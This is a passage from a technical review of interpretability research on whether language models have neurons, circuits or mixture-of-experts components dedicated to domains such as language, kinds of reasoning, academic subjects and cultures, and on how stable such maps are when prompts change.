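Arithmetic gives some evidence against this. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic tasks in different formats use the same neurons. One task uses symbols, as in "132 - 129 =", while another spells out "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals". The prompts have almost no words in common, and even the answers are in different forms.

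They also measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways. TF-IDF counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. GloVe averages a fixed vector for each word, and they did the same with Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors. SBERT, a small network trained to judge whether sentences mean similar things, gives a vector for each whole prompt. They sorted the tasks into four groups by each kind of similarity, as they had with the neurons. They then fitted a regression of the form

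overlap = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · same domain + *b*₂ · similarity

in which *b*₁ is the effect of sharing a domain that remains after accounting for the similarity of the prompts.

| Basis for comparing tasks | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Remaining effect of domain (*b*₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 | |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
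| Qwen input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of the text measures reproduces the four domains as well as the neurons do, and the remaining effect of domain is statistically significant in every row. But the effect is much smaller with SBERT, the only measure that takes whole sentences into account. A large language model represents meaning in more detail than SBERT does, so a better measure of meaning might reduce the effect further. The controls make it unlikely that the map reflects only shared words, but they rule out shared meaning less convincingly.

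The other control used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both versions of a pair correctly 77 percent of the time in language, but only 3 percent of the time in formal reasoning, 5 percent in physical reasoning and 9 percent in social reasoning. Its three reasoning scores were below chance because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times overlap across domains, compared with about 4.4 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance.

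Han and colleagues argue that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of physical and social words, so if shared meaning were enough to produce the map, GPT-2 should have produced it too. The result shows that the datasets don't automatically yield four groups. But attribution patching finds only neurons that affect the output, and GPT-2's output hardly depended on the difference between the paired prompts, so the method could have missed neurons for physical and social vocabulary. GPT-2 is therefore a weak test of whether a large model that uses these meanings would form the same groups.

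Format may also have an influence, since seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the social tasks begin with two solved examples laid out in the same way. In many of these tasks, the paired inputs also differ by much more than they need to. For example, a lamp shade falling on a tile floor might be paired with a racquetball hitting a wall. The answers may matter too. Attribution patching compares two specific answers, so it doesn't detect a neuron that favours all emotion words equally. But a neuron that favours "joyful" over "sad" could affect several emotion tasks, however the model worked out what the person felt.

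A stronger test would put the vocabulary of one domain into a task from another. The dose question does this, since it uses medical words but requires multiplication. If its top neurons overlapped with those for arithmetic as much as the neurons for plain sums do, vocabulary could not explain the overlap.

### Units found by comparing activations

Two other studies used a method from brain imaging called a localizer, which compares activity in two conditions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, and selected the units whose activations differed most. Ablating these units harmed language performance more than ablating the same number of other units. According to *New preprint* (2025), a notice from EPFL, the university where some of the researchers work, they analysed 18 models and also found units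 resembling the brain's networks for social and formal reasoning. Han and colleagues describe the results for reasoning as mixed.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, question even the result for language. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. These units could easily show the largest difference between any two conditions, and setting them to zero could damage almost any ability. The harm to language would then be weak evidence for a language network.

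Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, checked for this problem when they applied the method to grammar. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 percent of units (hidden-state dimensions) whose values differed most in size between the correct and incorrect sentences. When they did this separately on two halves of the data, the two sets shared 63 to 95 percent of their units. When they divided correct sentences at random into two conditions, the sets shared only 1 percent. If the method always selected units with large values, the random division should have produced high agreement too. This answers the objection for their comparisons, but sentences and lists of made-up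 words differ in many more ways than two groups of correct sentences do.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences with the same phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

Most kinds of grammar shared few units. The exception was agreement, where one word has to match another, as in "these boys" or "the actress stands". Two phenomena in the same agreement category shared 69 percent of their units for determiners and nouns, 40 percent for subjects and verbs, and 23 percent for words such as "herself". These percentages are fractions of one phenomenon's units, whereas the Jaccard index divides the shared units by all the units in either set. For 23 percent, the Jaccard index would be 13 percent, about the same as Han and colleagues' average within a domain. Phenomena from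 different agreement categories shared 15 to 23 percent of their units, but agreement phenomena shared only 6 to 8 percent with other kinds of grammar.

Some of this sharing may not be specific to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs so that the meaning changed but the grammar stayed correct. The units that responded overlapped 13 percent with the agreement units, close to the lower end of the range across agreement categories. They did not test whether ablating the units shared by two kinds of agreement harms both. Still, no unit was in the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general set of grammar units. They found similar results for agreement in Russian and Chinese, although the English agreement units overlapped only 10 percent with the Russian ones and 2 percent with the Chinese ones.

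### Circuits with little in common

Hanna and colleagues looked for whole circuits instead of single neurons. They compared five "formal" tasks, which concern linguistic form (not formal reasoning), with five "functional" tasks, which use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks include making a verb agree with its subject and completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower". The functional tasks include remembering which box contains an apple, choosing a year later than 1842, and naming the capital of France. If models have a language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap a lot with each other and very little with the circuits for functional tasks.

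They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used attribution patching with integrated gradients to score the connections between attention heads and MLPs, then kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections to recover 85 percent of the model's performance. The average circuit contained between 0.7 and 3 percent of all connections, depending on the task.

The median overlap between two language circuits was 0.15, only slightly more than the 0.11 between a language circuit and a functional one. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are nearly the same task. Three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects had an average overlap of 0.27. Grouping the tasks by their overlaps did not separate the language tasks from the others.

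Every circuit included every MLP, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran from one MLP to another. These connections might have hidden a difference between the two groups, so Hanna and colleagues removed them and compared the circuits again. The median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. In Llama-3 8B, plain sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating random tokens still overlapped with the language tasks by 0.09 on average, so the overlap did not arise just because the functional tasks were written as sentences.

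### Running one task on another task's circuit

The circuits looked different when Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could perform another. They ran the model on the second task with only the first task's circuit intact, then scored its performance with the faithfulness measure described earlier, where 0 is the performance with nothing kept and 1 is the full model's performance.

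| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two language tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

When the tasks were grouped by which circuits could perform them, all the language tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was clearer for circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs, or from single entries in these components' output vectors.

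The transfer is weak in absolute terms. Suppose the full model scores the right answer 4.0 above the wrong one, and 4.0 below it when none of its components are kept. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 would score the right answer about 3.1 below the wrong one, so the model would still choose wrongly. A typical circuit for one language task therefore can't perform another, though it helps more there than on a functional task.

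Overlap and transfer can differ because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 10. Their overlap is 10/190, or about 0.05, but the first circuit may still perform the second task well if those 10 connections account for most of the performance on it. If the circuits instead share 90 connections, their overlap is 0.82, but the first may fail the second task completely if it lacks the only path that carries information about the subject to the end of the sentence.

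Transfer is closer to what we want to know from a domain map because it accounts for how much each component matters. It also has weaknesses. Large circuits tend to perform other tasks better, and a circuit can score well because it happens to leave out components that work against the right answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Han et al. and Hanna et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The functional tasks in the older study would belong to several domains in the newer one, or to none, so we shouldn't expect them to overlap much with each other. The studies conflict mainly on how much language tasks overlap with other tasks, which is 1.0 percent in the newer study and 11 percent in the older one. Language tasks overlap with each other by 9.9 percent in the newer study and 15 percent in the older one.

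One likely reason is that Hanna and colleagues compared connections, while Han and colleagues compared neurons. If grammar and arithmetic use different neurons in the same two MLPs, their circuits can still share the connection between those MLPs. This could happen often, because Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, although language also has some in early layers. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with what they call neurons and found low overlap between all tasks. But these were entries in the components' output vectors, so the result doesn't show how much the tasks would overlap in MLP neurons.

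The number of components kept also matters. Han and colleagues kept a fixed, very small fraction of neurons, while Hanna and colleagues kept as many connections as they needed to recover most of the performance. The table below shows Han and colleagues' results with more or fewer neurons kept. Overlaps are averaged over the six models, and losses are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Loss within domains (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
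|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

For the top 5 percent of neurons, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across domains. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but that can't explain why ablating the top 5 percent lowers scores on other domains by 16.6 points. The few most important neurons seem to be fairly specific to a domain, while many of the less important ones serve several domains. A circuit that has to recover 85 percent of the performance will probably include many components that serve several domains.

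The choice of tasks may explain part of the remaining difference. Six of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks require a word to match another in number or gender, and three of these are versions of agreement between a determiner and a noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement tasks share unusually many units. Both tasks are agreement tasks in 15 of the 28 pairs of language tasks in Han and colleagues' study, compared with 3 of 10 in the older study. Han and colleagues could check how much this matters by recomputing the overlap among language tasks without those pairs.

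The effect of model size is harder to judge. Most of the models in Hanna and colleagues' older study did well on most of its tasks, with accuracies of at least 84 percent except in a few cases such as keeping track of objects. So although Han and colleagues' results for GPT-2 might suggest that separate neurons appear only in models that can do the tasks, size must matter for some other reason, if it matters at all. All five of the older study's models have between 124 million and 24 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues tested no models in that range. Han and colleagues' models were also trained to follow instructions, while Hanna and colleagues' were not.

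The two studies agree most when they measure effects on the output. Han and colleagues used ablations to test whether one task's neurons are necessary for another task, and Hanna and colleagues used a transfer test to check whether one task's circuit is sufficient for another. Both tests separate language from the other tasks. Only the newer study supports the finer division between formal, physical and social reasoning, and that division may not extend to other kinds of domain, since Armstrong and colleagues found no dedicated neurons for academic subjects. Applying the newer study's method to the older study's tasks in a model such as Llama-3 8B would show whether the disagreement about overlap comes from the method or from the models and tasks.

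## Whether academic subjects have neurons of their own

An auditor checking a clinical answer wants to know whether the model used medicine, an academic subject that doesn't match any of the kinds of reasoning Han and colleagues studied. In August 2026, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that academic subjects have no dedicated neurons, although languages and computer code do. They used the same method to test both kinds of domain in three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 MLP neurons in total.

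The researchers sorted multiple-choice questions by subject into quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For languages, they used passages of English, Spanish and Chinese, with code as a fourth domain.

### A neuron's share for a domain

As a formula, Armstrong and colleagues' measure of a neuron's selectivity for a domain *d* is

share(*d*) = *M*(*d*) / (*M*(1) + *M*(2) + *M*(3) + *M*(4))

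where *M*(*d*) is the average size of the neuron's activation, ignoring its sign, over all tokens in the inputs from that domain. Suppose a neuron averages 0.8 on biomedical questions, 0.2 on quantitative ones and 0.1 on each of the other two groups. The sum is 1.2, so its biomedical share is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. A neuron reaches the threshold of 0.60 when it is 4.5 times as active on one domain as it is on average on the other three.

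The experiment excluded the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest activity overall, because silencing those harms every domain. For each domain, it then set the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share to zero at every token and measured how much more harm this did than silencing the same number of random neurons.

In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues ran the models on complete multiple-choice prompts and examined the final token. The representations there clustered by the letter the model was about to answer, not by the content of the question, so the last token of an exam prompt can be a poor guide to its subject. They therefore computed the shares from the question text alone, without the answer options, and averaged over its tokens. However, this meant that they chose neurons by their activity while the model reads a question, then tested them on the choice of a letter.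 The method could not identify neurons that work only when the model compares the options.

### Subjects compared with languages

| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | None | 0.65 to 1.14% |
| Extra harm to the neurons' own domain | 12.1 to 18.1 points of accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Extra harm to other domains | 3.1 to 7.6 points of accuracy | −0.06 to 0.006 nats |
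| Largest overlap between two sets (Jaccard index) | 0.016 | 0.003 |

In all three models, even the neuron at the 99th percentile had a highest share of at most 0.388 across subjects, so it was at most about 1.9 times as active on the subject it responded to most as on the others. Yet a probe identified a question's subject from the model's activations more than 85 percent of the time. A model can evidently represent the subject through many small differences in activity, without any neuron that responds mainly to one subject, such as biomedicine.

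The harm to languages is measured in nats, the natural-log units of the model's prediction error. When the error rises by 3.37 nats, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 29. The largest single effect came from silencing the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B, which increased the error on Chinese by 8.58 nats and on English by only 0.013 nats.

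The low overlaps are weaker evidence of separation than they look, because the method rarely puts one neuron in two sets. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for Spanish leaves little for Chinese. Two random sets, each containing 2 percent of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.010. Nearly all the measured overlaps for both subjects and languages are below this, so the measure doesn't distinguish the positive result from the null one.

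### How flat the subject results are

In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, silencing a subject's neurons caused an average loss of 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others. This is a clear difference, although they describe the damage matrices for subjects as flat. Elementary science has about 450 questions and the other three groups have about 600 between them, so chance alone probably can't explain a gap this large.

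Some of the figures also conflict. The model with the smallest loss on other subjects, 3.1 points, lost at least 12.1 points on the matching subject. The ratio of the two losses is therefore at least 3.9, but according to the text every ratio is 2.4 or lower. The text also describes the damage from silencing subject neurons as no different from random damage at any set size, although the averages in the table are what is left after subtracting the random damage.

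One possible explanation is elementary science, since silencing its neurons harmed all four groups. Armstrong and colleagues say that silencing the other three sets harmed other subjects about as much as their own. For that to be true in the model with the ratio of at least 3.9, elementary science would have to lose about 39 points when its own neurons were silenced (4 × 12.1 − 3 × 3.1). That would be a strongly selective effect, which doesn't fit their description either.

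The difference between the averages is safer to interpret than the ratio. Armstrong and colleagues drew a single random set for each experiment, and an unusual draw would shift the figures for matching and other subjects equally, changing the ratio but not the difference. The difference is between 4.5 and 15 points, whichever models the extremes come from. Subjects therefore seem to have weakly selective neurons, far less selective than those for languages.

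### Separation in the training text

Armstrong and colleagues propose that neurons become dedicated to a domain if, and only if, its training text shares few tokens with the text of other domains. Chinese and English texts have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese leaves most of the parameters used for English unchanged. Questions about cellular respiration and differential equations are both written in academic English, so training on either changes largely the same parameters.

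This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Armstrong and colleagues trained no models and didn't measure how many tokens the domains share. They compared two groups of domains that also differ in several other ways.

The language test scores every token of a passage, while the subject test scores only the choice between four letters. Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where they may help to select Spanish words or Chinese characters. A neuron that helped to select medical words would have little effect on a choice between A, B, C and D. A fairer comparison would measure the prediction error on medical and legal passages.

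Averaging over tokens also favours languages, because nearly every token of a Chinese passage is Chinese, whereas a medical question may contain only one medical word. Suppose the dose question has 25 tokens, and a neuron activates at 5.0 on "paracetamol" and 0.5 on every other token. Its average is 0.68. If it averages 0.5 in the other three domains, its biomedical share is 0.68/2.18, or 0.31. That is far below the threshold, even though the neuron responds ten times as strongly to the drug's name as to other words.

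A researcher could test this account directly by training two small models on the same text, but replacing each token in one model's biology documents with a duplicate used only there. Biology would then have its own tokens in that model, with no change in content. If dedicated biology neurons appeared only in that model, token separation would be the likely cause.

### Culture as an intermediate case

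Culture falls between language and subject, since it concerns the content of a text but usually comes with its own language. Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons specific to six cultures in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They paired each culture with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. Their texts included proverbs, survey statements about values, and literature.

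For each neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero on text from each of six cultures, then scaled the six frequencies to add up to 1. The entropy of these scaled frequencies, −Σ *p* log *p*, is low when the neuron is active mostly for one culture. If a neuron is active on 30 percent of Danish tokens and 2 percent of the tokens from each other culture, its entropy is 0.96. The maximum, when all six frequencies are equal, is 1.79. They kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy. They identified language neurons the same way, using Wikipedia text, and removed them from the culture sets.

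Across four models, an average of 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained after this step. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the remaining neurons raised perplexity (the exponential of the prediction error) about 76 percent as much as silencing all the culture neurons did. Perplexity rose little for other cultures, and silencing random neurons had almost no effect.

Still, the method doesn't fully separate culture from language. A neuron that just misses the cut-off for Danish on Wikipedia counts as purely cultural if it passes the cut-off on Danish proverbs. The "pure" neurons may therefore respond partly to informal or literary Danish. Testing them on English texts about Danish customs would help settle this. Namazifard and Galke also report that no neuron was common to all the cultures, but their method was very unlikely to select one, because it picks neurons with low entropy and equal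 activity across cultures gives the highest entropy.

These results fit Armstrong and colleagues' account, since each culture's texts have largely separate tokens, but they fit equally well with the idea that this kind of measure detects differences present throughout a text.

### Models trained to separate subjects

Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence on the role of training. These models replace an MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

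*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a model with a separate expert for each domain of its training text. Removing the legal expert raised perplexity on legal text from 8.9 to 20.9, close to the 22.7 of a model retrained without legal text. Removing the medical expert raised perplexity on medical text from 12.4 to 18.6, compared with 21.9 for a model retrained without medical text. Subjects can therefore have their own components when designers assign them, even though legal and medical texts share most of their vocabulary.

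In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model without assigning subjects to its experts. The router had to choose experts for all the tokens in a document from one pool, which could differ between documents. They compared this model with a standard one. Both had 14 billion parameters and the same architecture and training text. For each subject area in MMLU, they kept only the most relevant experts and measured accuracy.

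| Experts kept | Loss in EMO (points) | Loss in the standard model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 15 |

The complete models scored about the same on MMLU, at 42.8 and 42.4 percent. The text was identical, so its tokens alone can't explain why subjects depended on small groups of experts in one model and on many in the other. The rule for choosing experts must matter too. This counts against "only where" as a general law, although experts aren't neurons and the models that Armstrong and colleagues studied have no router. The test also measures whether a few experts are enough for a subject. Showing that they are selective would require comparing the results with those for other subjects.

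### Specialisation in standard mixtures

In mixture models without such a rule, studies disagree about whether subjects use different experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models with 64 or 128 experts per layer. It divided MMLU into nine subject groups and found the six or eight experts with the highest average routing weight for each group. The overlap between two groups' sets averaged about 0.87. Two sets of eight that share seven experts contain nine distinct experts, so their overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. Most pairs of groups therefore differed by one expert or none.

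But by default they measured the routing at the last token of each question. If all the prompts end the same way, the router may choose the same experts there for every subject. Armstrong and colleagues' pilot shows that the final token of an exam prompt may reveal little about its content.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, counted all the tokens, and looked at neurons inside the experts. They studied six models, including versions of two of the three above, on medicine, mathematics, code, Chinese and chat. They scored each neuron by the total size of its contribution to a domain's text:

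score = √( Σ (*p* · *a*)² ) · ‖*v*‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation at a token, *p* is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. A neuron with a large activation scores low if the router seldom picks its expert.

They kept the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent. The corresponding Jaccard indices are 0.41 to 0.59 within a domain and 0.08 to 0.13 across domains, compared with 0.03 by chance. Han and colleagues' study lacked the baseline that the within-domain comparison provides. Format also had a large effect, since multiple-choice and free-form text in the same category shared only 35 percent of their top neurons, averaged over several set sizes.

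On average, 13 to 23 percent of experts held an unusually high proportion of a domain's exclusive neurons, and the router sent those experts more of that domain's tokens. Most of these experts served other domains too. Comparing only which experts rank highest can therefore miss differences in which neurons matter inside them.

Zhou and colleagues then set the top 10 percent of neurons for each domain to zero. Removing either of the two mathematics sets lowered accuracy on GSM8K to about 1 percent or less in every model, including one that had scored 97 percent. Removing the medical neurons lowered scores on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 5 to 38 points in five models. Removing random neurons lowered those models' scores by at most about 6 points.

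Always answering "yes" gives 55.2 percent on the medical test, and nine of the ten scores after removal were below that, so the models may have changed which answer they give most often as well as losing knowledge. In the sixth model, removing medical neurons raised the score from 14.6 to as much as 46.4 percent, because the model stopped answering "maybe" to nearly everything.

The experiments show that the models need these neurons for medicine and mathematics, but not that the neurons are specific to those subjects. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of removing each set only on tasks from the same subject, so we don't know whether the medical set also matters for mathematics. Each set also included neurons that other domains use. When each set contained 6.25 percent of the neurons, only 28 to 40 percent of those in a set were exclusive to one group of texts. Removing only the exclusive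 neurons and testing every domain would show how much each domain depends on each set.

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports that activating one highly ranked expert improved results on mathematics questions by 3 to 45 percent in ten models. This study also lacks a test on other subjects, so the expert could simply be useful for exam questions in general.

### Neurons for a single question

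In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024) reached a more positive conclusion about whether subjects have their own neurons. They used 552 multiple-choice exam questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography, mainly with Llama-2-7B. For each question, they used integrated gradients, starting from an activation of zero, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the correct letter. They averaged the results over three prompt templates and shuffled the answer options.

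Many neurons with high scores recurred across questions. Some promoted option letters, and others promoted punctuation or common words. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by

log( number of questions / (number of questions for which the neuron scores highly + 1) )

With 552 questions, a neuron that scores highly on 3 gets a factor of 4.9, and one that scores highly on 100 gets 1.7. Neurons that recurred in more than 30 percent of cases were also dropped, which left about 13 per question.

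The table shows the average percentage change in the probability of the correct answer after setting the chosen neurons to zero.

| How they chose the neurons | Question used to find them | Unrelated questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High activation | −45.4 | −45.1 | 1.0 |
| Contribution to the answer | −85.7 | −85.3 | 1.0 |
| Contribution, with less weight on recurring neurons | −59.3 | −33.6 | 1.8 |
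| The same, with common neurons removed | −27.7 | −5.0 | 5.6 |

Neurons chosen by their contribution were no more selective than those chosen by activation. The selectivity came from discounting and removing neurons that the model uses for many questions. The full method also had a much smaller effect on the answer, which suggests that most of what the model needs for an exam question isn't specific to that question.

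The test concerns single questions, so it doesn't show that a subject has its own neurons. Neurons for one fact about ATP would pass it without affecting any other biology question. Chen and colleagues based their claim about subjects on heatmaps, in which the combined neurons for each subject formed visible regions in the middle layers. The maps plot each neuron's layer against its position within that layer. Only the concentration in certain layers is meaningful, because the position is arbitrary: swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Chen and colleagues also found more overlap between subjects than between languages, in line with Armstrong and colleagues' later result.

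One experiment pooled the neurons for whole subjects and used the gradients at those neurons to predict the answers to new questions. The predictions were 96 percent correct in biology and 67 percent in chemistry, about as good as the model's normal answers. But each subject had only about 20 test questions, and the wrong options came from other subjects, so neurons that merely detected biology could have been enough to identify the only biological option.

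### Why kinds of reasoning gave a clearer result

Armstrong and colleagues found weak selectivity at best for subjects, while Han and colleagues found much stronger selectivity for most kinds of reasoning. The studies differ in how they chose neurons. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates a neuron's effect on the answer. Armstrong and colleagues used activations, which can be a poor guide to that effect, as Le and Li's experiments on language neurons showed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss relevant neurons. It ignores the sign of an activation, so a neuron with an activation of +1 on medical questions and −1 on all others would get a share of 0.25 in every domain.

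This can't be the whole explanation, because in Chen and colleagues' experiment, neurons chosen by their contribution to the answer were no more selective. Han and colleagues' use of minimal pairs may matter more. They compared prompts with much the same topic and format, and a neuron that was equally active on both scored zero. This removes most of the general-purpose neurons that Chen and colleagues had to filter out.

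The same cancellation can hide neurons that respond to a whole subject. If the pair is paracetamol and ibuprofen, a neuron that responds equally to any medical question scores zero, even if the answer depends on it. Neurons that distinguish the two drugs remain. Armstrong and colleagues' method can find the first kind of neuron, and Han and colleagues' method is better suited to the second, so both results could be right.

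Questions on a biomedical exam may have little processing in common, because the exam includes recall of anatomy, reasoning about experiments and some arithmetic. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that narrower subjects might show more structure than their four groups.

Model size may contribute, since Han and colleagues' models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and Armstrong and colleagues' had 1.5 to 7 billion. Among the smaller models, the harm from removing language neurons increased with size, from 1.82 to 3.37 nats. But these three models come from different developers, so differences in training could also explain the increase.

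The results differ less than the papers' wording suggests. Han and colleagues found much smaller effects when they replaced neurons' values with averages. In that test, removing physical reasoning neurons harmed other physical tasks only about three times as much as removing one domain's neurons harmed tasks in other domains. Armstrong and colleagues' subject averages are consistent with ratios between 1.6 and 5.8.

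### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could compare the explanations within one family of models, such as Qwen2.5, which includes the 1.5B model from the subject study and the 32B model from the reasoning study. The test would need minimal pairs for narrow subjects such as pharmacology, contract law and physical geography, all in the same format and each requiring the model to recall a single fact. Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks would serve as a positive control.

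In each model, the researcher would choose equal-sized sets of neurons in three ways: by domain share, by attribution against each neuron's average activation, and by attribution between the two prompts of a pair. The researcher would then replace the activations in each set with their averages and measure how much performance drops in every domain. The test questions would have to cover facts that weren't used to choose the neurons, because neurons for one drug would otherwise be mistaken for neurons for pharmacology.

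| Result for subjects | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Both attribution methods find selective neurons, but domain share doesn't | Activity misses neurons that matter |
| Only attribution between paired prompts finds them | Shared content hides them |
| Any method finds them in the 32B model but not in the 1.5B model | They appear with size |
| No method finds them in either model, though attribution finds them for reasoning | Subjects lack neurons of their own |

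The results could also support two explanations at once, for instance if only paired prompts worked, and only in the larger model. Even if no method found neurons for pharmacology, a model might still have separate neurons for paracetamol and ibuprofen. A map of the knowledge the model uses on the dose question would then have to list facts instead of subjects.

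## Whether the map survives a change of prompt

A map of the dose question describes one prompt, whether it lists subjects or single facts. An auditor would also want to know whether it holds when somebody asks the same thing differently. Prompts can change by degrees:

| Change | Example for the dose question |
|---|---|
| New example of the same task | The child weighs 24 kg instead of 20 kg |
| Reworded instruction | "State the dose in milligrams" instead of "How many milligrams should the child get?" |
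| New template | A form with the fields "Drug" and "Weight" instead of a sentence |
| New question format | Four options to choose from, or a statement to mark true or false |

The first three changes leave the knowledge needed to answer almost the same, but the last may change it. If the options are 3, 30, 300 and 3,000, a model could pick 300 from a rough idea of how large such doses are, without multiplying anything.

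A map can therefore change because the method is noisy or because the model processes the two prompts differently. In the second case, the map should change. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs to know how much change noise alone would produce.

### Two reference points for an overlap

The two baselines used to compare medicine with arithmetic also apply to two wordings of one task. They are the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between random halves of the same data. If the circuits for the two wordings had an overlap of 0.43, rewording would appear to have changed much of the circuit.

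If two halves of the original prompts have an overlap of 0.54, this is roughly the most that we could expect from any comparison, because the wording is the same in both. With a chance level of 0.03, the reworded circuit is

(0.43 − 0.03) / (0.54 − 0.03) ≈ 0.78

of the way from chance to the ceiling, so most of the apparent change is noise.

Splitting the data in half lowers the ceiling for two reasons. Each half's circuit is noisier than one from the full set, and the two halves contain different questions, while the original and reworded prompts usually contain the same ones. The similarity between the original and reworded circuits can therefore exceed the ceiling. A fairer test would compare one half in the original wording with the other half in the new wording.

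### New examples of the same task

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines causal traces of individual prompts. Meng and colleagues had found an early site in the MLPs and a late site in attention, but many of the factual traces in this paper don't show that division. Neither do traces of grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". An auditor with a single trace of the dose question can't assume it will look like the published average.

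Some single neurons are much more stable across prompts. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, Niu and colleagues searched for neurons that help the model choose between words such as "this" and "these". They paired each of these words with many nouns and placed every pair in 1,000 sentences. For each pair, they kept two to five neurons that scored highly in most of the sentences. One neuron appeared for every pair with "these" or "those", and a different one for most pairs with "this" or "that". The search favours neurons that recur across sentences, but it doesn't require them to recur across nouns. However, editing the activations of such neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices, so a neuron can appear consistently on a map without having much effect on those choices.

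Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives a formal definition of stability. Instead of keeping a fixed number of connections, it gives every connection *e* a score

*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(full model)]

where *L* measures the model's performance. The researcher divides a task into subtasks, computes the scores for each subtask, and compares two subtasks *s* and *s*′ with a similarity measure *K*. A model is ε-stable on the task if

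average of *K*(*c*ₛ, *c*ₛ′) > ε

when the researcher draws the two subtasks at random, with common subtasks more likely to come up. If there are several ways to divide the task, the condition must hold for all of them. For *K*, Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two subtasks rank the connections in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 79,000 connections, and divided the task into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. When subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as equivalent, they fell into about five families, such as sums whose numbers are equally long and sums whose first number is longer. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family. The number of addition circuits therefore depends on the threshold, but the division isn't arbitrary, because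 the model's accuracy also differed between families. Swapping the two numbers in a sum, which can't change the correct answer, changed accuracy by more than 20 percent in some cases.

The rank correlation does not require a cut-off, but it counts every connection equally. Most of the 79,000 connections probably contribute very little to a sum, and noise may determine their order. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without the correlation between two samples of the same subtask for comparison.

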